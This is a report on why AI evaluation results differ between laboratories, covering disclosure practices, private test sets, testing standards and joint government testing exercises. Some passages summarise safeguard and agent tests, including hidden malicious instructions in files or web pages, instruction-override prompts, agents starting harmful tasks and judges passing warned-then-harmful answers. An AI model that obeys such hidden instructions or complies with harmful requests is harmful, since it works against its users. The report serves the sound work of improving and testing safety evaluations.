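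Tiered access lets qualified outsiders check work that would be unsafe to publish, so it is better than having to choose between full publication and silence. But it also moves some of the minimum record out of public view. Under the Forum's scheme, only trusted networks would learn how evaluators had enhanced a model for the test, even though enhancement can change the score a great deal. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted that information to be public. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on enhancement, which would at least show whether two laboratories had made similar efforts.

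The Forum also lets evaluators consider a test's result when deciding what to publish. If a test reveals a serious weakness in an unreleased model, they may withhold the model's name or most of the findings. This is reasonable in a single case, but across many tests it would skew the public record toward reassuring results. Evaluators could reduce this bias by announcing each test before they run it and later confirming that they finished it, even if they publish nothing else. Some experts the Forum consulted ask for more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. This is a good rule because outsiders need to check whether the test was hard enough to find that ability.

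Secrecy also reduces trust. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that secret government evaluations give worried outsiders no real assurance and invite suspicions of favouritism, whether the government approves a model or blocks it. It accepts that evaluators should withhold details that would help attackers. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the institutes keep monitoring the factors behind their decisions to share information. Regularly reviewing these decisions would stop a laboratory from keeping an attack secret long after the developer had fixed the weakness.

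### Private item sets

Keeping some items private protects a benchmark and can reveal contamination. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent on 500 published items and 82 per cent on 500 private ones. The gap of 8 points has a margin of error of about 4.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is evidence of contamination only if the two sets were equally hard to begin with, which evaluators can check by testing models trained before the items were published.

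A small gap is less informative, because developers can use published items to generate thousands of similar ones for training, which may raise scores on both sets. ISED therefore concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the items would substantially reduce the risk, and says that evaluators still disagree about how large that proportion should be.

The developer can also see private items if a laboratory sends them to the model through the developer's service. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection as much as model owners do, and that current methods protect evaluators particularly poorly. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the items or training on them, but the laboratory may be unable to check whether the developer complies.

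A neutral host can protect both dataset owners and model developers. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which some participants supply unpublished datasets and others supply models. NIST runs the models on the data in an isolated environment and plans to publish each score with its metric and uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, so it is not yet clear whether developers will hand over their most valuable systems. Everyone also has to trust the host, since outsiders can't check the test items for wrong answers or ambiguous questions. Researchers found the errors in τ-Bench Airline because they could read the tasks.

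Private test sets need outside reviewers who may read the items under a confidentiality agreement, and a date on which the host will retire and publish old items. Until then, the host can publish a digital fingerprint of the whole file. Laboratories with access could use it to confirm that they had tested on identical items, and once the file is public, anyone could check that nobody had altered it.

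## What existing standards and guidance specify

A complete record lets readers see why two laboratories got different results, but only after the tests are over. Standards could align the laboratories' methods beforehand. Existing standards and guidance for AI testing do this only in part. Nearly all are voluntary, and they leave most of the choices that affect a score to the laboratory.

### Five kinds of standard

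People use the word "standard" for documents with quite different purposes. The table shows what each kind could settle for the refund agent.

| Kind of standard | What it settles | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of terms | "Reliability" means performing as required, without failure, for a stated time |
| Process | The steps of testing | Assess the risks, write a plan, run the tests, document the results |
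| Test method | Items, settings and scoring | These 300 conversations, ten attempts at each, refunds checked in the payment database |
| Reporting | What the laboratory discloses | Settings, number of attempts, invalid runs |
| Competence | Who is fit to run the test | Staff have shown that they can validate a judge |

NIST took its definitions of safety, reliability and robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary standard. ISED's list of what evaluators should disclose could serve as the core of a reporting standard. Competence standards are the basis of laboratory accreditation, in which an outside body checks whether a laboratory can do the tests it offers. Few documents specify a test method. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, available in Britain as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), comes fairly close to doing so, but it covers only the robustness of neural networks and sets no thresholds.

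Two laboratories can comply fully with the same process standard and still report figures that are not comparable. Suppose both assess the refund agent's risks, plan their tests accordingly and document everything. The first laboratory decides that mistakes with ordinary customers are the main risk, so it writes 180 ordinary requests and 20 fraudulent ones. The second is more concerned about fraud and writes 100 of each. If the agent handles 98 per cent of ordinary requests and 70 per cent of fraudulent ones correctly, the first laboratory should expect a score of 95.2 per cent and the second 84 per cent. A retailer that requires 90 per cent would launch the agent based on the first score but not the second.

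A reporting standard that required separate results for each type of request would solve much of this problem, because readers could compare the laboratories' results on ordinary requests and on fraud attempts separately. The fraud results would still not be comparable if one laboratory used cleverer fraud attempts than the other. To prevent that, the laboratories would need a common test method that used the same set of fraud attempts for every retailer.

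### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind many technical standards, are writing a series on testing AI. Its parts have reached different stages.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft (2026) |
| 7 | Red teaming | Approved project (August 2026) |
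| 8 | Generative systems that turn text into text | Approved project with a working draft (June 2026) |

ISO/IEC (2025) issued Part 2 as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing or on which experts don't yet agree enough for a full international standard. It applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series on software testing, to AI. According to the introduction to the final draft, 29119 supplies general concepts, test processes, documentation templates and test design techniques (ISO/IEC, 2025). Testers first identify the AI system's risks, then choose tests to suit them. The draft's clauses deal with levels and types of test, including special tests of data quality and of AI models, and with ways to measure how much of a system the tests have covered. No clause is devoted to a language model's settings, to judges or to confidence intervals.

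The two laboratories with different mixes of fraud and ordinary requests could both satisfy such a document. Part 2 has to be general because it covers every kind of AI system. One of its clauses, for example, concerns systems built from hand-written knowledge, for which a rule about temperature would make no sense.

*Part 3* will cover verification and validation, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. The agent that puts full card numbers in its emails because its specification says so would pass verification but fail validation. ISO/IEC referred the first final draft back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and has since issued a second (ISO/IEC, 2026).

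ISO/IEC registered Part 7, the red-teaming project, in April 2025. Its scope includes terminology, choosing objectives and lines of attack, planning and running an exercise, and reporting the findings. Sixteen months later, the German standards body's project list still showed it as an approved ISO/IEC work item. Because Part 7 is meant for all types of AI system, it is unlikely to specify how many attempts a red team should make on a chatbot.

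Part 8 is narrower, so it could be more exact. In their proposal, ISO/IEC experts call current methods fragmented and say that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants common ones. They expect a standard to make results easier to compare, but they plan a qualitative document without technical details such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could then follow Part 8 with 50 prompts and another with 5,000. If neither saw a failure, the 3/n rule would give upper limits on the failure rate of about 6 per cent and 0.06 per cent, yet both could truthfully report no failures under the same standard.

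The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model. Part 8 addresses systems that turn text into text, so it would cover what the refund agent writes to customers, but it is unclear whether it would cover the payments the agent makes.

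Singapore announced the proposal in April 2026, when it hosted more than 250 experts from over 35 countries at a meeting of the responsible committee. Indiplomacy (2026) described the announcement as the introduction of a new international standard. In June, ISO/IEC's catalogue still listed Part 8 as under development, so no laboratory could yet claim to comply with it.

### NIST AI 800-2, stage by stage

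NIST's guidance deals directly with language models. NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. It is arranged in the order of the steps in a test.

*Objectives and benchmarks.* Evaluators first state what they want to find out, then select benchmarks that measure it. The draft separates established practices from emerging ones, such as measuring the best or worst behaviour instead of the average when the stakes are high. For the refund agent, the worst case might be the largest sum it wrongly pays out in 300 conversations, which an average error rate would not show.

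*Implementation.* Evaluators next design the protocol, write the code, run the test, track the results and look for bugs. Four principles guide the protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These principles can conflict. A prompt tuned to one model may bring out its full ability but make the comparison with another model less fair, and realistic simulations of customers cost more than multiple-choice questions. The draft lets evaluators decide how to balance the principles, so two evaluators can make different choices.

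*Analysis and reporting.* The draft identifies two sources of variation that add together: the randomness in a model's output and the choice of items. It warns that the analysis may miss others, such as the format of the prompt or the conditions in which an agent works. It advises evaluators to consider publishing item results next to the totals, and to qualify their claims. Releasing transcripts is another emerging practice. NIST's AI 800-3 adds statistical methods for this stage.

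An evaluator who follows AI 800-2 will probably produce a better test and a clearer report. Two evaluators who follow it can still choose different benchmarks, prompts, scaffolds and numbers of attempts, but readers should be able to see those differences in their reports.

### What commenters wanted NIST to change

The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received. Some organisations published their own.

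Princeton University researchers, drawing on their study of agents, want reliability to be a separate evaluation objective and a fifth principle for protocols. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also want evaluators to vary instructions, data formats and working conditions, to ask agents how confident they are, and to report how serious the failures were. A claim should state whether the agent will assist a person or work alone, because an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough to draft replies for a clerk but not to replace the clerk.

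A buyer would learn much more from these additions, but they are expensive. Running 300 conversations five times makes 1,500 conversations. If the laboratory also runs a reworded version, a version with changed data formats and a version with tool failures, five times each, the total is 6,000. A large developer can afford that more easily than a small testing firm. NIST could require repeated runs for agents that act without supervision and leave the rest as advice, although Princeton asked for more than that in its comment.

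Civil rights groups' objections concern the first stage of evaluation, when evaluators choose what to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 18 organisations signed, concludes that the most consequential decisions come at this stage. It draws on a test of several language models that recommended houses to potential buyers. A careful benchmark of factual accuracy will not reveal that a model steers buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods.

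The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to test for two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that outcomes are worse for one group even though the model applies the same rule to everyone. The groups also want NIST to support public benchmarks for these fields. These would do more to make results comparable than general advice to consider fairness, because laboratories could run the same test items.

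In NFHA's housing test, manual checks also found invented facts and faults in the prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. Another practical problem is that a provider may withdraw the judge model an evaluation depends on. If a laboratory has to switch judges between two tests, it can't tell whether a lower score reflects the tested model or the new judge. NFHA asks for documented plans for replacing a judge. Such a plan would need to include regrading some of the old answers with the new judge while the old grades are still available.

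The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. It asks NIST to cover tests used for certification and to address the needs of readers without technical training. The criticism is fair, because the draft is written mainly for technical staff. A rough protocol can be enough for an engineer comparing two prompts, but an insurer who uses the score to set premiums needs to know that another laboratory would have got nearly the same result.

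In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited AI 800-2 as an initial public draft. NIST had said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and its November draft on uplift is one of these.

### The TEVV-Athlon draft

AI 800-2 assumes that a suitable benchmark already exists. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced another draft, AI 200-2, for cases where none does, and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment from "events" and "tools". These produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

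*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. A retailer, for example, might first decide that it wants fewer wrong refunds without slower service. It would then design a simulated week of customer conversations as an event, with a program that reads the payment database as a tool, and treat correct refunds and waiting time as separate blocks. After running the simulation, it would ask what it can conclude about its own shop from the data and what remains unknown, such as how the agent would cope with the January sales.

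The framework is a deliberately flexible process, so another retailer with different aims would build a different simulation, and the two sets of results could not be compared. This does not matter to a retailer that wants to know whether its own agent is ready, but it is a serious limitation for a buyer with reports from two suppliers who each built their own assessment.

### What the Network's guidance leaves out

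The guidance that the Network completed in July 2026 builds on AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who run existing tests. Besides elicitation and judges, it covers choosing a benchmark and keeping records. It advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that strong models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. They should also look for a human or other baseline, because a score of 10 per cent may be poor on one test and impressive on another. They should number each version of the evaluation, keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's, and mark every log as a debugging, development or final run.

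These habits make it easier to find out why two results disagree. If two laboratories both used version 1.2 of a test but one accidentally published its development run, readers can tell from the labels. The guidance also defines preregistration as documenting and approving the experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluation begins, and calls it best practice. Preregistration would prevent a laboratory from choosing its objective after seeing the score.

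The limits of the guidance matter as much as its advice. It excludes:

- tests of safeguards, including red teaming and automated refusal tests;
- tests of agents, although many of its practices also apply to them;
- tests of tendencies;
- uplift studies with human participants;
- assessments that need specialists to judge whether a model performs at a professional level;
- open-world evaluations, a newer type of test.

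The guidance also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. It therefore covers hazardous capability in part, but does not cover safeguard resistance or tendency, the other two quantities that reports on AI safety tend to confuse. A laboratory could follow all of it and still have no common method for testing whether fraudsters can persuade the refund agent to pay them.

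For some of these subjects, the Network refers readers to AI 800-2, METR's sample protocol and Rabanser and colleagues' reliability metrics for agents, and for uplift studies to RAND, a research organisation. These references are useful, but laboratories that follow different ones will still use different methods. The Network also does not say which steps a laboratory with little money should put first, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Third-party evaluators are often short of money, so many will have to answer both questions for themselves.

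### European and American duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Providers can show how they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test as run and is not due to a methodological error. Signatories must also elicit a model's abilities thoroughly, use qualified teams and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

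These requirements are demanding, but they describe the qualities of a good test without specifying which test to run. Appendix 3 doesn't name a benchmark that every provider must use or set a limit on how far two laboratories' results can differ for a test to count as reproducible. Two providers can therefore both comply while publishing figures for hacking ability measured on different simulated networks with different budgets. The AI Act was written as if standardised protocols already existed, but the standards bodies are still working on their drafts.

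For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, covers quality management. It governs a company's processes, so it would not make test scores comparable.

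In the United States, an audit duty in Illinois begins in 2028, and auditors there will need criteria to audit against.

### Whether to fix test methods now

Some differences in how laboratories run tests serve no purpose. HELM and LM Evaluation Harness scored LLaMA 65B differently on the same benchmark, with no benefit to the model's users. A standard that specified either procedure would have removed the difference, even if it had picked the worse one. In image classifier testing, AutoAttack has already given laboratories a common set of attacks that need no tuning, and the RobustBench leaderboard then made results comparable across defences.

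The Box Commons argues that insurers and certifiers already rely on test results. If so, waiting also has drawbacks, because they will use whatever figures they can get. Without a common method, a developer can choose the laboratory or protocol that makes its model look best.

In 2025, NIST planned to draft a general standard on AI testing and offer it to the international committee through an American standards group. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* explains that the draft would not prescribe methods because they were changing so much. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, welcomed this. Its members include leading AI developers, who would have to undergo any compulsory test, so its support is weak evidence that flexibility serves the public, and NIST's own reason is a stronger argument.

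Recent benchmarks support NIST's view. Half of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline turned out to have errors. If a standard had made those tasks compulsory, laboratories could have reported closely matching results that all reflected the same errors. Tests also become outdated. METR described its new task suite as nearly saturated by February 2026, only weeks after introducing it. ISO and IEC work much more slowly. For Part 2 of the 42119 series, the last step alone, from the start of the final vote to publication, took about five months.

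Marks, a risk consultant, adds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, which NIST also discusses in the TEVV-Athlon draft. He has seen security assessments turn into checklists that organisations complete without learning whether they assessed the right risk. He fears the same will happen with AI, and wants managers to ask what an evaluation was meant to find out and what it didn't test. His evidence is his own career, but his concern is plausible because developers can tune a model on any test they know in advance. His argument is better suited to a company examining its own system than to a government comparing ten models, because the company can learn a lot from a test that nobody else uses, while the government needs results it can compare across models.

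ISED says that closer alignment can improve comparability, but that rigid rules may encourage gaming or hold back better methods. A workable compromise is probably to standardise the rules for counting results, which stay useful for longer than the test items. For example, a rule to report success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts would have suited a chatbot in 2023 and suits an agent now. The same is true of rules on how to treat ties, time-outs and cheating, and on which confidence interval to use. Standards bodies could set these rules now and leave the test items to organisations such as MLCommons, which can replace them as they go out of date and number each version. This would not prevent gaming, but it would remove many of the differences in results that have nothing to do with the systems tested.

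### Gaps in the main documents

The table compares the documents laboratories can already consult. It omits the unfinished parts of ISO/IEC 42119, as well as AI 200-2, because each organisation designs its own assessment under that framework. "Required" applies to companies that have signed the EU code, and "absent" means the document has no specific provision on the point. Even where a cell is marked "required" or "advised", the document usually leaves the choice to the evaluator.

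| | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Network guidance | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Advised: choose tests by risk | Advised: choose benchmarks that fit the objective | Advised: check relevance, difficulty and contamination | Required to be valid, but no common items |
| Settings | Absent | Advised: document them | Advised: document and justify them | Required: thorough elicitation, but no common settings |
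| Scoring | Absent | Advised | Advised: same criteria and graders for every model | Absent, apart from the general rule on validity |
| Uncertainty | Absent | Advised: statistical analysis | Advised: standard errors or intervals | Absent, apart from the general rule on validity |
| Reporting | Advised: documentation templates | Advised: methods, item results and qualified claims | Advised: state the objective and keep full logs | Required: report to the EU's AI Office |
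| Assessor competence | Absent, apart from a clause on who takes part in testing | Absent | Absent | Required: qualified teams |

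## Comparing laboratories with shared tests

Two laboratories can follow the same guidance, fill in the same record and still report different scores for the refund agent. Several laboratories have to test the same thing and compare their results to find out how much their scores are likely to differ, which measurement specialists call an interlaboratory comparison. Chemical and medical laboratories do this routinely, but AI testers have only begun to.

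### Variation within and between laboratories

ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, describes the usual design for comparing laboratories. An organiser divides a uniform sample, such as drinking water that contains lead, among several laboratories. They all follow the same written method, and each repeats the measurement under unchanged conditions. The spread of one laboratory's repeats shows how repeatable the method is, and the differences between laboratories show how reproducible it is.

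For the refund agent, the sample would be a fixed version of the agent, and the method would be a full protocol with the same 200 conversations. Suppose that six laboratories each run the test twice and get these scores, in per cent:

| Laboratory | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| B | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| C | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| D | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| E | 84 | 82 | 83 |
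| F | 84 | 88 | 86 |

The variance of two results is half their squared difference. Averaged over the six laboratories, it is 4, so the standard deviation within a laboratory is 2 points. The six averages have a variance of 18, but 2 of that (4 divided by two runs) comes from variation within laboratories. The remaining 16 gives a standard deviation between laboratories of 4 points. Since the variances add, one run in a randomly chosen laboratory has a standard deviation of:

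reproducibility standard deviation = √(2² + 4²) = 4.47 points

The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result. About 95 per cent of differences are therefore smaller than 1.96 × √2, or roughly 2.8, times the single-result standard deviation. This limit is about 12.5 points for single runs in two laboratories and 5.6 points for two runs in the same laboratory. If one laboratory reports 84 per cent for the refund agent and another reports 74 per cent for a rival, they might have found a 10-point gap even if they had tested the same agent.

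Even unlimited runs in each laboratory would lower the limit only from 12.5 to 11.2 points. A retailer would do better to have one laboratory test both agents, because whatever raises or lowers that laboratory's scores will often affect both. But a scaffold can suit one model and hamper another, as the CORE-Bench results showed.

The number of laboratories matters more. With six laboratories, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation of their averages runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. With three, the interval is barely informative, at 0.5 to 6.3 times.

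### The pilot exercise of November 2024

The Network of government institutes that wrote the July 2026 guidance has run three joint exercises. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the pilot, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, using both Inspect and Moonshot. All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. These tests were already too easy to distinguish between strong models, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

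| Institute | GSM8K (per cent correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States even used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to their limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected for both, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

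For SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American institute spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's. The figures after the ± signs match one standard error for benchmarks of this size, so the gap is nearly 19 times the standard error of the difference. A laboratory's error bar does not measure how much its score would change with another laboratory's prompt.

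The American institute also ran a multilingual knowledge test, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute's prompts used English examples of step-by-step reasoning for every language, which may have contributed to that gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In February 2025, the Network published a test of how well safeguards hold in different languages. Institutes and other government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English and nine other languages, including French and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual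 property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A judge model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked them. These reviewers rated an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's as acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, though on privacy they were weaker in English.

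The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin Chinese, but on fewer than 5 per cent in some other languages. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice.

Japan's detailed figures show how such a judge can distort a comparison between models. Annotators found 81 of 400 answers from one model unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. They found 30 of 400 answers from the other model unacceptable, and the judge caught 11. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted, so its specificity was perfect for both models, but its sensitivity was 51 per cent for the first and 37 per cent for the second. By the judge's verdicts, the weaker model gave unacceptable answers 3.7 times as often as the other, compared with 2.7 times by the annotators'.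 The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, so the judge may have missed more than these figures suggest.

Translation and annotation sometimes changed what the test measured. The Malay translation of one prompt changed "forge" someone's handwriting to "copy" it, which is a more innocent request. Another prompt, about a poem by T. S. Eliot, was meant to test respect for copyright, but the Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. Models also didn't always answer in the language of the prompt. One answered more than 75 per cent of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score is largely a score for answers written in English.

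### Agents and their judges

The third exercise, from July 2025, covered agents. It aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The same nine participants took part as in the multilingual exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise's two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

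To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore ran two agents once on each of 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, some included a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and others could go wrong if the agent was careless, such as by sending a document to one of two people with the same name. The agents used simulated tools.

One agent passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other 23 per cent, but a pass did not always reflect good safeguards. Canadian annotators found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they couldn't operate the translated tool. Agents may also have resisted hidden instructions because they understood them poorly, so a more capable model could be less safe in Farsi. An agent that refused a harmless task failed, even though it had done no harm. France recommended separate pass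 rates for each kind of task, which seems right because the overall rate combines caution and competence.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two judge models graded the same runs. One disagreed with people on an average of about 23 per cent of tasks (15 to 36 per cent, depending on the language), and the other on about 28 per cent (23 to 41 per cent). Some disagreements concerned partial compliance. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judge models did not.

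Seah and colleagues infer that agents are harder for judges to grade than conversations. That is plausible, but the annotation method had also changed. After complaints about the multilingual exercise, the organisers moved the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet, so part of the increase may come from annotators working more independently.

France also found that the instructions unnecessarily required the judges to identify the type of task the agent had received before grading its behaviour. The testers already knew the type, so France wrote a shorter version that gave it to the judges and added a question about whether the agent's tools had worked.

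Translating tools was harder than translating prompts. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to find it, so the tool failed. Similar differences could arise between laboratories that each translate the same test.

Even the same runs could produce different scores. For one agent in English, Canada's part of the report gives a pass rate of 57.1 per cent and France's gives 60. The report doesn't explain the difference, but leaving eight unscorable runs out of the total could account for it, since 89 passes are 57.1 per cent of 156 tasks and 60.1 per cent of 148.

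### Agent settings in hacking tests

In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 mostly easier challenges. They started with standard settings (a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens) and then changed one setting at a time.

Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on InterCode by about 39 per cent, although the model tried more than twice as many different actions. Model F's score hardly changed. One likely reason is that F's settings excluded very improbable tokens and E's did not, so temperature alone doesn't describe how a model's tokens are selected. The test report's summary attributes the decline to Model F, apparently by mistake, since the detailed results and the statistical analysis both show it for E. South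 Korea varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in a separate test of fraud and leaks and found no significant effect.

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes because the model kept repeating itself. Stronger models may make better use of a larger budget, so this finding doesn't justify a general limit.

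The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. On InterCode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F had mixed results on 45. A laboratory that made only one attempt could easily have reported a different set of solved tasks.

Removing a single tool had little effect overall, because the agents ran the same commands another way. Extra instructions to reason in steps did not help.

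Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. One prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Both models failed another task every time. Transcripts showed an agent trying to download a file that its sandbox couldn't reach, although staff could open it in an ordinary browser. A laboratory with different network settings might have seen successes on that task and reported a more capable model.

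### What the exercises could not show

Only the pilot produced scores from several laboratories that readers can compare. The standard deviation of the three GSM8K scores was 3.4 points before debugging and 0.9 after. For SQuAD2.0, where the prompts were deliberately different, it was 4.7 points. These figures are the closest available to a reproducibility standard deviation for language models, but each comes from only three laboratories, so the true value behind the 0.9 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The institutes published no repeated runs, so nobody can separate variation within a laboratory from variation between laboratories.

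The scores before debugging are a better guide to what readers of independent reports should expect. A laboratory working alone has no other scores to compare with its own, and Singapore might never have looked for its error if the other two scores hadn't been higher. The corrected scores show how closely three laboratories can agree when they share their code.

In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese with slightly different hosting. Comparing their results with Singapore's could have shown how much the laboratory affects scores, but Vij and colleagues do not make that comparison. They describe repeated runs in English and Japanese as "sufficiently consistent" without reporting how much the results varied. Each language also had its own annotators, often only one, so a difference between Telugu and French scores could come from the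 model, the translation or the person who graded the answers.

The agent exercise had the same weakness. Singapore ran all the main tests of fraud and leaks. In the hacking tests, the institutes split the settings among themselves, and the report gives no standard score for each institute. If one laboratory tests high temperatures and another tests new prompts, their results could differ because of the setting or the laboratory.

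In a proper study of variation, every institute would run the same model on the same items several times, with a fixed protocol, and submit its scores before seeing anyone else's. The study would need more than three institutes, and the Network has enough members. Using a cheap open model would keep the cost modest. The human labels would need the same treatment, with people from several institutes grading the same transcripts in one language.

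### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST's July 2026 programme for testing models on unpublished data, tries to avoid differences between laboratories by doing all the testing in one place. Every model gets the same items and scoring, so a difference between two models' scores can't come from one laboratory's choice of items or grader, though it could still come from a set-up that suits one model better.

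The first tasks, listed in NIST's *AITE Overview*, all measure how well models analyse images:

- *Quantum dots:* from a chart of electrical measurements, the model judges whether a tiny semiconductor device contains one dot, two or none (641 trials).
- *Genomics:* from a picture of a small region of the genome, it decides whether software has identified all the listed genetic variants correctly (10,000 trials).
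- *Public safety:* from three frames of a video, it decides whether they show a public safety event (3,000 trials).

Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on safety analysis, but none of these tasks tests whether a model resists misuse or stays within its instructions. Although spotting an emergency in a video matters for public safety, a high score would not show that the model itself is safe.

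By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one system, "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genomics task was 0.561, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.549 to 0.572. The name suggests that this is the plain average of the two kinds of error. If so, random guessing would score 0.5, and the model did slightly worse. On the other tasks, it had a mean squared error of 0.27 and a detection cost of 0.069, where lower is better. With only one model listed, readers cannot yet use these results to tell which systems are best.

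NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect models to perform similarly on new data or tasks, because the programme has so few of either. It adds that some generalisation might become possible with many datasets. The programme's road map has four phases, and in the current one NIST accepts very few new tests and models while it works out its procedures.

AITE can make models comparable without doing the same for laboratories. Even if AITE grows to hundreds of tasks, a retailer will still need an outside laboratory to test its refund agent, and NIST's scores won't show whether that laboratory tests well.

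### Frozen reference models

A chemist can check an instrument by measuring a reference material whose lead content is already known. AI laboratories could do the same with a frozen reference model. Several laboratories would first test the model thoroughly and agree on its score for a given protocol. Any laboratory could then run the model alongside the system being tested. If the agreed score is 80 per cent and repeated runs vary by 2 points, a result more than twice that far from it, below 76 or above 84, is a reason to look for a fault before trusting the other system's result.

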